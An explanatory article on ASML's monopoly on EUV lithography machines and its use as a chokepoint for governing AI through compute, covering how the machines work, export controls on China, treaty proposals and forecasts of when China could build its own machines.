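# ASML as a chokepoint in arguments for governing AI through computing power

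## ASML's EUV machines and their place in making AI chips

ASML is a Dutch company that makes lithography machines, which chipmakers use to print circuit patterns onto silicon. It is the only company that sells lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Chipmakers use EUV machines to make the most advanced processors, including the ones that train and run large AI systems. TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States all buy them. The Dutch government has not licensed any for export to China since 2019.

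ASML matters to people who study AI governance because AI developers need computing power, or compute, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Very few firms can make those chips, and all of them depend on ASML for EUV machines. Writers on the subject call such a step a chokepoint, meaning a step that has very few suppliers, is hard to replace, and that everyone downstream needs. Some of them hope governments could use it for compute governance, which means influencing who develops AI, and how, through control over compute or information about it. Whether ASML offers governments that influence depends a good deal on the machines and on why nobody else makes them.

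### How lithography works

Chipmakers build a chip in layers on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. In *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*, a 2024 case study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, John VerWey compares the process to developing a photograph. The factory, or fab, covers the wafer with a film of material and then with photoresist, a chemical that reacts to light. The lithography machine uses light to project a shrunken image of a mask, which carries the pattern of one layer, onto the resist. Workers then develop the resist, etch away the material it leaves exposed, strip off the remaining resist and start on the next layer. According to the *Strategic report* in ASML's 2025 annual report, a wafer can spend up to six months in the fab and go through hundreds of steps.

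How fine a pattern the machine can print depends on its light and its optics. Engineers use a formula called the Rayleigh criterion:

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the smallest structure the machine can print, and λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how well the optics gather and focus that light, and k₁ covers the improvements engineers can make by tuning the process. A smaller λ or a larger NA gives a finer pattern.

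ASML's best older machines, known as immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, use light of 193 nanometres (nm) and keep a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the NA to about 1.35. A standard EUV machine uses light of 13.5 nm but has an NA of only 0.33. Dividing wavelength by NA gives 143 nm for immersion DUV and 41 nm for EUV, so at the same k₁ a wavelength fourteen times shorter makes the pattern about three and a half times finer. This is still a large gain, because halving a feature's width in both directions lets four fit in the space of one, and a chip with more transistors can do more calculations.

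The industry calls each generation of chipmaking technology a node, such as 7 nm or 5 nm. A smaller number means a more advanced process, though the number no longer matches the size of any feature on the chip.

### Inside an EUV machine

No ordinary lamp or laser gives off enough light at 13.5 nm, so the machine makes this light from tin. It fires 50,000 droplets of tin a second, each 30 micrometres across, into the path of a powerful laser. The laser strikes every droplet twice, first to flatten it and then to turn it into a plasma, which gives off the EUV light. The tin reaches about 220,000 degrees Celsius, according to *Challenges to Chokepoints*, an essay by Dylan, a former policy lead at the UK AI Security Institute.

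Air and glass both absorb EUV light, so the machine has to keep the light in a vacuum and steer it with mirrors, where older machines use lenses. Each mirror consists of hundreds of layers, each nanometres thick, and VerWey ranks the mirrors among the most flawless materials ever produced. They send the light to the mask, which is also reflective in an EUV machine, and more mirrors shrink the image and focus it on the wafer. The machine then shifts the wafer slightly and prints the next chip.

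ASML sells two families of EUV machines. The standard NXE line has been on the market since 2013, and its current model processes 220 wafers an hour. The newer EXE line, which the industry calls High NA, raises the numerical aperture to 0.55 to print finer patterns with the same light. Customers had run more than 400,000 wafers on High NA machines by the end of 2025, but ASML doesn't expect high-volume manufacturing with them to start until 2027.

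### What immersion DUV can do instead

A chipmaker without EUV can use multipatterning to print finer details than its machine can in a single exposure. It exposes the same layer several times, and each exposure adds part of the pattern. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, from the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, says immersion DUV with multipatterning can reach as far as the 7 nm node. TSMC began producing 7 nm chips in 2018, before any product made with EUV had gone on sale.

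VerWey cites an ASML estimate that a 7 nm chip takes nine lithography steps with EUV and 34 with DUV. ASML has an interest in that comparison, but it is not disputed that DUV takes more steps. The extra exposures need more masks and photoresist, take longer, and create more chances for defects, so a fab that uses DUV this way gets fewer good chips from the same floor space. The 7 nm floor is better understood as the point where cost and yield (the share of chips that work) become unfavorable than as a hard optical limit.

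Chipmakers use EUV only for the most intricate layers and print most layers with older DUV machines, even on their most advanced chips. A fab making AI processors therefore needs both kinds of machine.

### From the machine to the data centre

Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI processors, designs its chips but owns no fabs. TSMC makes the chips, and VerWey names Nvidia's leading AI training chips among the products that EUV makes possible. The finished processor goes into a package with stacks of fast memory. Manufacturers mount the packages in servers, which cloud companies and AI developers install by the thousand in data centres.

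SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the memory used with AI processors, which also requires lithography. Advanced memory has become a large market for EUV machines. heise online's *Lithography systems* reported that memory makers bought more from ASML than processor makers did in the first quarter of 2026. A description of the supply chain that includes only ASML, TSMC and Nvidia therefore omits the buyers of many of ASML's machines.

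At 220 wafers an hour and nine EUV steps per wafer, one NXE machine running nonstop for a year could print the EUV layers of about 210,000 wafers, each with room for several dozen of the largest AI processors. Real output is lower because machines stop for maintenance and newer nodes need more EUV steps. Even so, a few dozen new machines a year can support the world's growth in advanced chips. ASML says that about 95 per cent of the lithography systems it has sold in the past 30 years are still in use, so a halt to new sales would leave a large fleet in operation.

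### How ASML came to be the only supplier

Research on EUV started before ASML existed. VerWey traces it to 1981, when scientists in the United States began testing whether soft X-rays could form images for microscopes and telescopes. Hiroo Kinoshita, an engineer at the Japanese telephone company NTT, saw a use for soft X-rays in chipmaking. When he presented his first results in 1986, his audience did not believe him. The same year, AT&T Bell Laboratories made a similar proposal to the US government, but reviewers objected that nobody would ever need to print features as small as 0.1 micrometres in silicon.

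American government laboratories took up the work in the late 1980s, and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA started a lithography programme in 1991. Intel put in $200 million in 1992. The Department of Energy later ran short of money and stopped funding its EUV programme, so Intel stepped in to keep the researchers together. In 1997 it formed EUV LLC, a consortium that AMD, Motorola, Micron and IBM also joined at various points. Intel and its partners committed $250 million to the national laboratories in exchange for access to more than a hundred government researchers and the rights to the resulting inventions.

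The consortium still needed a company to build and sell the machines. Nikon and Canon of Japan led the world in lithography sales in the mid-1990s, but the US government would not let the consortium license its technology to Japanese suppliers. Intel pushed for ASML, but some American officials objected that taxpayer-funded research would end up with a foreign company. To gain entry, ASML promised to build a factory in the United States, buy 55 per cent of the components of its future EUV machines from American suppliers, and share what its own European research programme had learned. It joined in 1999. A former head of EUV LLC later blamed the exclusion of the Japanese firms for the lack of competition in EUV.

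Two years after joining, ASML bought the lithography business of Silicon Valley Group, following a long national security review. This made ASML the largest lithography company in the world and gave it an advantage with Intel, which had been Silicon Valley Group's customer. It also left the United States without a lithography supplier of its own. Dylan adds that Silicon Valley Group held an EUV licence, and that the purchase left ASML as the only lithography company with access to the American patents.

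EUV LLC closed in 2004 with one prototype and many unsolved problems, and in 2005 a keynote speaker predicted that "No one will ever print a wafer for profit with EUV." Canon gave up on EUV in 2009 and Nikon in 2011. ASML was running short of cash, and in 2012 it turned to its customers. Intel committed $4 billion, and Samsung and TSMC $1 billion each, for research and for shares in the company. The last big obstacle was the light source. ASML offered $2.5 billion for Cymer, the Californian firm developing it, and the two companies solved the problem with help from the German laser maker Trumpf. ASML shipped its first production machine in 2013, and the first consumer products with EUV-made chips reached buyers in 2019.

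American policy partly explains ASML's monopoly, because it kept Nikon and Canon out of the best-funded EUV programme. But both companies worked on EUV by other routes and later gave up, which suggests that the difficulty and cost of the engineering would have reduced the number of competitors anyway.

### Parts, suppliers and American content

According to VerWey, copying an EUV machine would involve 100,000 parts from 5,000 suppliers, along with 3,000 cables, 40,000 bolts and two kilometres of hosing. The machine weighs about 180 tonnes and ships in 40 containers. ASML reportedly makes only 15 per cent of it in-house.

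These numbers deserve a little caution. ASML's annual report counts 5,100 suppliers for the entire company, so the figure of 5,000 may well describe its purchasing as a whole. Dylan, meanwhile, puts the light source alone at more than 450,000 components, which fits with VerWey's 100,000 parts only if the two are counting different things. The total matters less than the handful of suppliers for which no obvious substitute exists:

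| Part of the machine | Supplier | Tie to ASML |
|---|---|---|
| Mirrors | Zeiss (Germany) | ASML owns 24.9 per cent of the subsidiary that makes them, which works only for ASML |
| Light source | Cymer (San Diego, California) | ASML owns it |
| Laser that drives the light source | Trumpf (Germany) | Outside supplier |
| Vessel for the light source | VDL (Netherlands) | Outside supplier |

According to AI Futures Project, ASML's contracts bar its core suppliers from selling EUV components to anyone else, so a would-be competitor cannot order the same parts. A fab also has to get several other things it needs from Japan: AGC and Hoya make the blanks for EUV masks, Lasertec inspects them, and JSR and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo are among the main makers of photoresist.

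ASML sells know-how as well as hardware. Its engineers work alongside the machines in customers' fabs. Dylan gives the example of replacing the wiring around the light source's nozzle, which people can learn only by doing.

ASML is Dutch, but much of the work behind its EUV machines is American. Besides Cymer, ASML has its biggest research site outside Europe in Wilton, Connecticut, on the old Silicon Valley Group campus. In San Jose, California, its subsidiary HMI develops tools for finding defects. ASML also builds its EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy. These ties give the US government legal grounds to claim a say over where the machines go.

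### Output and prices in 2026

ASML recorded sales of only 48 EUV machines in 2025, 44 standard and four High NA, up from a total of 44 in 2024, according to its *Financial performance*. It sold 279 DUV machines that year, and Tom's Hardware counts 131 of those as immersion models.

ASML does not publish a price list. Tom's Hardware reports EUV system revenue of €11.6 billion for 2025, which averages about €240 million across 48 machines. heise online puts High NA machines at about €350 million and standard ones at €170 million to €200 million. The range for standard machines looks too low or out of date, because excluding four High NA machines at €350 million each still leaves an average of about €230 million for the other 44.

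In July 2026 ASML (2026) put its capacity for the year at around 65 standard EUV machines and 130 immersion DUV machines. It planned to increase both by 30 per cent in 2027 and was looking into another 30 per cent for 2028, which would bring standard EUV capacity to about 85 machines and then 110. By October, ASML expected planned supply to fall short of demand in both years and was looking for ways to exceed the 2028 figure, according to chief executive Christophe Fouquet, quoted in Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). While the shortage lasts, supplying a machine to one chipmaker means making another wait. Some customers have already asked about orders for 2030.

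## The argument for governing AI through the chip supply chain, and its theoretical limits

Governments could use ASML's position in two ways. Selective denial means withholding machines or chips from particular countries or firms while others keep buying. General restraint means limiting the growth or use of compute for everyone, for example under an international agreement. The policy case for using chokepoints was first made for selective denial, aimed at China. People worried about AI itself later adopted it, and some want general restraint, which requires separate arguments.

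### Keeping China dependent

Saif Khan made the case for denial in two briefs for CSET. The earlier one, *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China* (2020), mostly describes the controls then in force. The United States already required a licence to send EUV machines to China, but not to send graphics processors, the chips that train most AI systems. Officials approved most licence applications, but were much stricter with companies on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that the US government considers a security concern.

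One of those companies was Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory maker accused of stealing trade secrets from Micron. It had just built a $6 billion plant when the United States listed it in 2018. Staff from the American toolmaker Applied Materials left the same day, and engineers from KLA-Tencor, Lam Research and ASML soon followed. The plant stopped work in 2019. Khan suggests that ASML may have cooperated because its machines were of little use without American tools for the other steps. If so, the United States had leverage over the plant that didn't depend on lithography.

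*Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021), the later brief, proposes a strategy in which the United States and its allies deny China the equipment for advanced fabs, so that China has to keep importing advanced chips. The allies could then block particular uses, such as military AI, nuclear weapons design and surveillance, while still selling chips for ordinary commercial use. Lithography suits this plan because each type of machine is used for a particular range of nodes. A fab that can't get the lithography machine it needs has no reason to buy the rest of the production line.

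Khan wanted the Netherlands and Japan to withhold immersion DUV machines as well as EUV machines from China. He estimated that a cut-off at 5 nm would leave China making chips that cost less than twice as much as the best available, while a cut-off at 28 nm would leave it making chips that cost 13 times as much.

None of this would reduce the world's supply of compute. Khan points out that global demand for chips does not depend on where the fabs are, and he expects companies to build fabs in allied countries instead of in China. He counts this as a benefit of the policy.

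The historian Chris Miller's *Chip War* (2022) traces chips as a source of military and economic power from the Cold War to the American campaign against Huawei. Miller presents the EUV machine as the product of an international network of suppliers, and ASML's monopoly as one of the points where the United States and its allies can put pressure on China. He discusses AI mainly as a reason states want advanced chips. He does not argue that AI could escape human control or that governments should limit its development, so the book is evidence that chokepoints give states power, but not evidence for or against using that power to restrain AI.

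### Compute as the easiest input to govern

The fullest argument for compute governance came from 19 authors at OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, Cambridge and elsewhere. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, name four properties that make compute easier to govern than anything else that goes into AI:

- It is detectable, because a large training cluster contains tens of thousands of chips and can draw as much power as a town.
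- It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it.
- It is quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed.
- It comes from a concentrated supply chain, in which a few firms dominate design, lithography and fabrication.

The authors rate compute high on all four and don't rate data, algorithms or talent high on any. People can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost, and nobody can recall an algorithm after publication. Talent is hard to measure, and civil liberties rightly limit how far a government can control researchers. These ratings are judgements, and the authors admit that their focus on deep learning, which uses a lot of compute, skews the comparison.

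"Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" describes three uses for control over compute. Visibility means knowing who is building large systems, such as through a chip registry or reports from cloud providers. Allocation means steering compute towards some projects or countries and away from others. Enforcement means stopping people who break the rules, perhaps with chips that won't work in large clusters without permission. Almost all of the paper's proposed mechanisms act on finished chips and data centres. It cites EUV mainly as evidence that the supply chain is concentrated and slow to expand, though it mentions that less efficient substitutes might do.

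In their discussion of allocation, Sastry and colleagues consider changing the overall pace of AI, the part of their paper closest to general restraint. A government could cap the number of AI chips made each year, but that would raise prices, discourage investment in new fabs and give the government no say over who got the chips. Alternatively, one or more governments could buy most of the leading chips and release them gradually from a "compute reserve". Even the reserve would only slow AI down, since the total supply of chips would keep rising and existing chips would stay in use. Sastry and colleagues describe power over the pace of a whole field as sweeping, and leave open whether anyone should have it.

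Proponents of governing AI through compute also compare it with uranium. Enriching uranium and training a model both need scarce equipment and a lot of money, and both can lead to safe or harmful products. Inspectors have tracked nuclear material for decades, and the chip supply chain is easier to track in one respect, because some steps in chipmaking have only one manufacturer, while each of the dual-use goods on the international nuclear control list has between six and 59.

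The comparison between chips and uranium has limits, as the authors say. Chips emit no radiation that border guards could detect, and once someone releases a trained model, others can run it without repeating the training. A chip is also more like a centrifuge than uranium, because it does the processing. In that comparison, ASML supplies the equipment for making centrifuges, which is one step further from anything dangerous.

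Monitoring computing power could invade privacy or leak commercial secrets, controls on it could slow economic growth, and centralizing control could entrench whoever holds it. The controls might also fail because algorithms become more efficient, some dangerous models need little computing power, or the countries and companies shut out find ways around them.

### What a treaty would ask of chipmakers

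The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, has drafted an international agreement for general restraint in AI development. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) assumes that building superhuman AI with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. The full draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of the number used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, and monitor those above 10²². Anyone with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

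Chipmaking equipment has a narrower role. Coalition members would deny it, along with AI chips, to countries that stayed outside. Chipmakers inside the coalition could keep working while inspectors tracked new chips and located existing ones. Even under this treaty, then, equipment would be denied selectively, and members would be restrained by limits on what they do with chips.

Scher and colleagues consider dismantling the chips and the supply chain. A country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, giving others time to react. They chose the milder version to keep the agreement politically possible and existing AI services running.

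MIRI argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, fabs and cloud access could enforce a halt without worldwide membership. ASML would help such a treaty most by making it hard for a country outside it to build its own chip supply.

Success at selective denial is weak evidence that general restraint would work. Denial requires ASML and its government to give up one group of customers, and the remaining chipmakers gain from losing a competitor, whereas general restraint requires everyone to give up growth, including the countries whose cooperation makes denial possible. China is also the target of denial but would be a founding member of an agreement on general restraint. Denial might still help bring about such an agreement, since a government can offer to relax its controls. Khan suggests such a bargain over Chinese subsidies, though not over AI.

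### If EUV sales stopped today

If governments went further than MIRI's draft and stopped ASML from selling EUV machines to anyone, the effect would depend on how many AI chips the existing machines can make.

Dylan Patel, who runs the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, gave an estimate in a March 2026 interview. Filling a one-gigawatt data centre with Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about 55,000 wafers of 3 nm chips, 6,000 of 5 nm chips and 170,000 of memory. A 3 nm wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times. Together, the wafers for one gigawatt need roughly 2 million passes. Patel assumes that a machine handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 per cent of the time:

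2,000,000 ÷ (75 × 0.9 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 3.4

He rounds this to three and a half machines running for a year per gigawatt. His figure of 75 wafers an hour is about a third of the rated speed of ASML's current model. Many machines in use are older and slower, but he probably still underestimates what they can produce.

Patel put the number of installed machines at 250 to 300. Deliveries since March have probably raised it above 300, so 300 is a cautious figure for the end of 2026. The table compares a halt at that point with ASML's plans, assuming sales of 85 machines in 2027 and 110 a year from 2028. It shows how many gigawatts of AI chips the machines could make in a year if they made nothing else.

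| End of year | Machines if sales continue | Gigawatts a year if sales continue | Gigawatts a year after a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 300 | 86 | 86 |
| 2027 | 385 | 110 | 86 |
| 2028 | 495 | 141 | 86 |
| 2030 | 715 | 204 | 86 |

A halt would therefore remove about a fifth of potential output by the end of 2027 and nearly 60 per cent by the end of 2030. The effect is large but comes late, and the world's stock of compute would keep growing throughout. If half of the machines' time went to AI, they would add 43 gigawatts a year, over 20 times the total capacity that Patel says OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Growth would stop only when old chips wore out as fast as new ones arrived, at about 215 gigawatts if chips last five years.

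Chipmakers would also adapt. They could move more capacity from phones to AI, although Patel thinks most of that shift has already happened. They could also make AI chips on older 7 nm lines, which don't need EUV. Patel considers this possible if compute becomes valuable enough, but warns that the loss in performance would be larger than raw speeds suggest, because spreading a model over more, weaker chips means moving more data between them.

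Withholding service would have a stronger effect than halting sales, though it is hard to say how quickly. The proposed MATCH Act in the US Congress would ban servicing for some machines in China. Khan thought that machines could take years to fall into disrepair without servicing, but was writing about China's older equipment. EUV machines depend more on ASML's engineers and would probably fail sooner. Fujian Jinhua's collapse is a poor guide to the timing, because its plant was still starting up and lost its American tools and materials at the same time. Cutting off photoresist might work faster than halting sales or service, since a fab uses it up continually.

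Shutting down ASML's machines remotely would be the fastest way to use the chokepoint. Bloomberg reported in 2024, citing people familiar with the matter, that ASML could remotely disable TSMC's EUV machines if China invaded Taiwan. Disabling every customer's EUV machines would immediately end most production of advanced chips, including those for phones and ordinary servers. AI chips already in data centres would keep working, so a government that wanted to limit training would have to control those chips as well.

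### Better algorithms and copied models

Limits on hardware become less effective as developers learn to reach the same level of ability with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level falls threefold each year. At that rate, a level that takes 10²⁴ operations to reach now would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, below the point at which their own treaty starts monitoring. They conclude that an agreement has to restrict AI research as well as chips, which is a much more intrusive demand.

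Sastry and colleagues answer that better algorithms help everyone. As long as more compute still makes systems more capable, the most capable systems will come from the few developers with the most chips, and regulators can find those developers. This is a good reply if the aim is to keep one country ahead of another, but it is weaker if the aim is general restraint, where the worry is that a system becomes dangerous at some fixed level of ability, whoever is ahead.

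Some dangerous systems may never need much compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth as many as GPT-4. Controls on chipmaking equipment do little to constrain a project of that size.

Distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is mostly a problem for selective denial of chips. A company without enough chips can use it to gain some of the benefit of a rival's chips. Patel expects this to get harder as AI companies sell finished work and withhold the model's reasoning. Distillation would be less of a problem for a worldwide halt, because developers could still copy existing models but would have no stronger ones to learn from.

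### Blunt tools, concentrated power and racing

A lithography machine prints whatever pattern is on the mask, so ASML cannot sell one that makes phone chips but not AI chips. Sastry and colleagues estimate that AI processors for data centres made up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips by number in 2022. Their share of wafers was higher, because they are far larger than phone chips, and it has grown a great deal since. By March 2026, according to Patel, Nvidia was TSMC's largest customer. A limit on EUV machines would now affect AI more than it would have in 2022, but it would still make phones and computers scarcer. The usual answer is to control equipment broadly and chips narrowly, as Khan proposed for China. That works when someone else can supply the ordinary chips, but nobody could do so under a worldwide limit.

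Control over compute also gives a few people a lot of power. Sastry and colleagues worry that governments could use it to suppress dissent, or that large companies could use the regulator for their own ends. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. This argument persuades only people who already think superintelligence is likely and that its makers could control it. Export licences for machines are less intrusive than monitoring data centres, since they don't require anyone to look at what a computer is doing, but they let a handful of officials decide which countries can make advanced chips.

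Denial might also make a race worse. Sastry and colleagues warn that export controls can raise tensions and give the excluded country more reason to build its own supply chain. Khan has the opposite fear, that a China with its own advanced chips would start arms races. Much depends on whether China would have held back if it had been able to buy freely, which is very hard to know. Denial could at least give the leading country time to be careful. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and a shortage of chips in China might lengthen that. But export controls don't make the leader use the time for safety, and it could use it to extend its lead instead.

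### Other places to apply control

ASML is one of several points in the chip supply chain where a government could intervene. Companies further along the chain know more about what a chip will be used for, and cutting off supply there takes effect sooner.

| Control point | What it can tell apart | When a cut-off takes effect | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML's machine sales | Countries and fabs | Over several years | Installed machines keep working |
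| TSMC's production | Chip designs and customers | Within about six months, as unfinished wafers run out | Other chipmakers, and chips already made |
| Chip sales | Buyers and destinations | With the next delivery | Smuggling, and chips already sold |
| Cloud services | Customers and, roughly, types of work | Almost at once | Private data centres, and customers who use several providers |

Cloud providers are in the best position to enforce rules about use. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, assesses 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware and finds that providers' billing and usage records can be used now. In tests, software has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise their work.

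ASML's machines make a good chokepoint because they are very hard to hide or divert. Smugglers can carry chips across a border, but Khan found no precedent for diverting chipmaking equipment in China, since the machines fill rooms, break easily and usually need the maker's help to install. Controls on them therefore suit slow, lasting denial of access, but work poorly for enforcing a rule that has to distinguish a permitted training run from a forbidden one.

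A treaty would need that distinction, but the technology to make it is not ready. Ansari cites an estimate that chips with built-in meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. He warns that chipmaking may not stay concentrated for much longer than that. ASML's monopoly may be most useful to supporters of a treaty for the time it could give them to build those meters.

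## What the controls have done to Chinese chipmaking, and how long the monopoly may last

How long ASML's monopoly can hold China back depends on what chips China can make without EUV machines and how soon it can build its own machines. China has gone without them since 2019, so its chip industry is the longest test of selective denial so far.

### Advanced chips without EUV

SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, was making and selling 7 nm chips by 2022, according to *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. SMIC used ASML's immersion DUV machines with multipatterning, as TSMC had done four years earlier. A ban on EUV machines alone was therefore unlikely to keep China from making 7 nm chips, and any effect should appear at more advanced nodes.

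SMIC has progressed slowly. Patel's firm, SemiAnalysis, studied SMIC's most advanced process, N+3, by taking apart a Huawei phone processor. N+3 packs transistors about as densely as TSMC's N6, a refined version of 7 nm, but it needs far more multipatterning and is less mature and more expensive. TSMC now makes chips at 2 nm.

TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) predicts that N+3 yields will be too low for data-centre AI chips, which are much larger than phone chips and so more likely to contain a defect. Suppose 70 per cent of phone-sized chips work and defects fall at random. A chip six times as large works only if all six phone-sized areas are free of defects, a chance of 0.7⁶, or about 12 per cent. The American Enterprise Institute cites an estimate that SMIC's 5 nm process costs 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC's, with yields as low as 20 per cent. A chipmaker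 with EUV would have no reason to accept those costs and yields, but Huawei can't buy from TSMC and is willing to pay.

### Huawei's AI chips

In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026), writing for the research group Epoch AI, estimate that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's 6 million or so. Huawei's flagship chip for the year, the Ascend 950, has about a seventh of the computing speed of Nvidia's B300. Huawei's total output of computing power would therefore be roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. They expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030.

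Estimates of Huawei's Ascend chip production in 2025 differ by a factor of four. The US House Select Committee on the CCP reported in October 2025 that the US government expected no more than 200,000 chips, while one outside analysis expected 800,000. Both could be roughly right, because the government was counting chips made in China, and the American Enterprise Institute says that most of the 800,000 used TSMC silicon that Huawei had stockpiled before sanctions took effect.

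As that stockpile runs out, Chinese fabs would have to make most of the 1.5 million chips for 2026, several times as many as they made the year before. That would be fast growth for an industry under controls, and far above the outside analysis's forecast of a fall to about 300,000 if memory remained scarce. The comparison is rough because "chip" can mean one piece of silicon or a finished package with several, as Epoch AI notes in the full report behind Somala and Bye's summary.

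Huawei says it can keep improving its chips without EUV by stacking layers of logic, a design it calls LogicFolding. Its semiconductor chief, He Tingbo, promised 1.4 nm chips by 2031, three years after TSMC's target, according to Fortune (2026). Somala and Bye expect stacking to reach Huawei's AI chips in 2030, two years after Nvidia reportedly plans to stack better silicon. Stacking fits more transistors into a package, but every layer still has to go through a lithography machine, so it does little to increase the total number of transistors a fab can print.

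### What China's DUV purchases show

China bought 26 per cent of ASML's immersion DUV machines in 2022, 45 per cent in 2023 and 70 per cent in 2024, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. The 2024 share comes to about 90 machines. After the Dutch government restricted ASML's best immersion models, Chinese orders for two of them fell to zero, while orders for the older NXT:1980i, which can also make 7 nm chips, nearly tripled.

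The American Enterprise Institute estimates that those 90 machines could support several million 7 nm-class wafers. It assumes that each machine can make 2.4 million passes over a wafer in a year, which requires running at full speed without stopping. Huawei would need only about 130,000 wafers to meet its 2026 target of 1.6 million pieces of logic silicon, if a wafer holds 60 of them and a fifth work. Lithography machines are therefore probably not the main limit on Huawei's output now, although many of them make other chips. The House committee points to a shortage of fast memory.

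These counts don't show what would have happened without controls. SMIC was behind TSMC before 2019, and China lost access to EUV machines, other advanced tools and TSMC's factories within a few years, so the effects are hard to separate. The 70 per cent share also depends on how much other customers bought, and some of the Chinese orders were stockpiling ahead of new rules. The teardown of N+3 is better evidence about EUV because it links the lack of a machine to extra multipatterning, though some of the difference could come from TSMC's greater experience.

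### A forecast from ASML's own history

AI Futures Project has made the most explicit forecast of when China will replace ASML's machines. It estimates when Chinese EUV machines will be in large-scale commercial use at 5 nm, and Chinese immersion DUV machines at 7 nm. It uses base rates, which are simple forecasts from how long the same thing took before.

One method of estimating how long the monopoly may last assumes that China would take as long to develop EUV as the original developers did. That took 23 years, from the founding of the EUV LLC consortium in 1997 to TSMC's first 5 nm production in 2020. China named EUV as a goal in its "Made in China 2025" plan of 2015, so it would reach the same point in 2038. If serious work began only in 2021, after Huawei lost access to TSMC and turned to Chinese toolmakers, the date would be 2044.

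The other method matches China's best machine to an old ASML machine. AI Futures Project compares a Chinese EUV prototype from 2025 with the demonstration machines that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008. Commercial 5 nm production followed those machines by 12 to 14 years. At the same pace, China would reach it between 2037 and 2039.

For immersion DUV, counting from the start of development gives an estimate of 2032 to 2038. The matching method compares a Chinese 28 nm prototype from 2025 with ASML's machines of 2007. From 2007, ASML took eight years to ship a machine capable of 7 nm, and TSMC took 11 to begin production at that node. Adding those intervals to 2025 gives 2033 to 2036.

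These ranges show what happens when the forecasters change a date. They are not probabilities, and they all rest on the history of one company and its customers. Counting from Kinoshita's first results in 1986 would add 11 years to the first EUV forecast, while counting from 1999, when ASML joined the consortium, would take two years off. The DUV forecast is also biased towards late dates, because nobody was trying to make 7 nm chips in 2007. ASML spent part of that time waiting for the industry to need them, and China doesn't have to wait. This matters less for EUV, which chipmakers wanted long before it worked.

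### How other forecasts compare

Analysts at the Swiss bank UBS studied patents for light sources and lasers and placed China about where ASML was in 2004, according to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*. ASML mass-produced EUV machines 15 years after that, so at the same pace from 2026, China would do so in 2041. Patents are an imperfect guide, because the Chinese project is secretive and can copy existing machines. In March 2026, Patel said he expected fully Chinese DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030.

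| Forecast | Immersion DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, from the start of development | 2032 to 2038, in commercial use at 7 nm | 2038 to 2044, in commercial use at 5 nm |
| AI Futures Project, from matching machines | 2033 to 2036, in commercial use at 7 nm | 2037 to 2039, in commercial use at 5 nm |
| UBS | 2028 to 2031, high-volume manufacturing | No viable machine within a decade |
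| Patel | By 2030, fully Chinese machines | By 2030, pre-commercial machines |

The forecasters disagree less than their dates suggest. ASML's EUV machines could have been called pre-commercial from 2006 to 2019, so Patel could be right about 2030 and AI Futures Project about the late 2030s. They disagree more clearly about DUV, though China could make immersion machines in volume some years before those machines are good enough for 7 nm.

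Loose wording is also a problem for surveys. In 2021 CSET asked seven experts when China would have an "internationally competitive" lithography industry, a phrase that could mean several things. AI Futures Project finds the RAND Forecasting Initiative's forecasts useful but similarly sensitive to wording. The CSET survey is more informative about causes. Its experts rated skilled people as China's most important bottleneck in chipmaking equipment, about as important as investment, blueprints and machines to inspect combined.

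### The Chinese machines so far

Reuters reported the EUV prototype in December 2025. The Chinese government runs the project, apparently with a lot of help from Huawei. Its engineers built the machine partly from old ASML parts and other parts bought second-hand through intermediaries. Some of the engineers used to work at ASML, and sources told Reuters that the prototype would have been "nearly impossible" without them. The machine produces EUV light but has not made a working chip. WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026) reported that Richard Yu, who heads Huawei's consumer business, confirmed in October 2026 that China was developing its own EUV lithography.

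China is further along with immersion DUV. By July 2026 a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, had begun producing the machines, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). It planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. Together, those would be little more than a quarter of what China bought from ASML in 2024 alone. The newspaper's source said the machines still needed testing and were far from matching ASML's.

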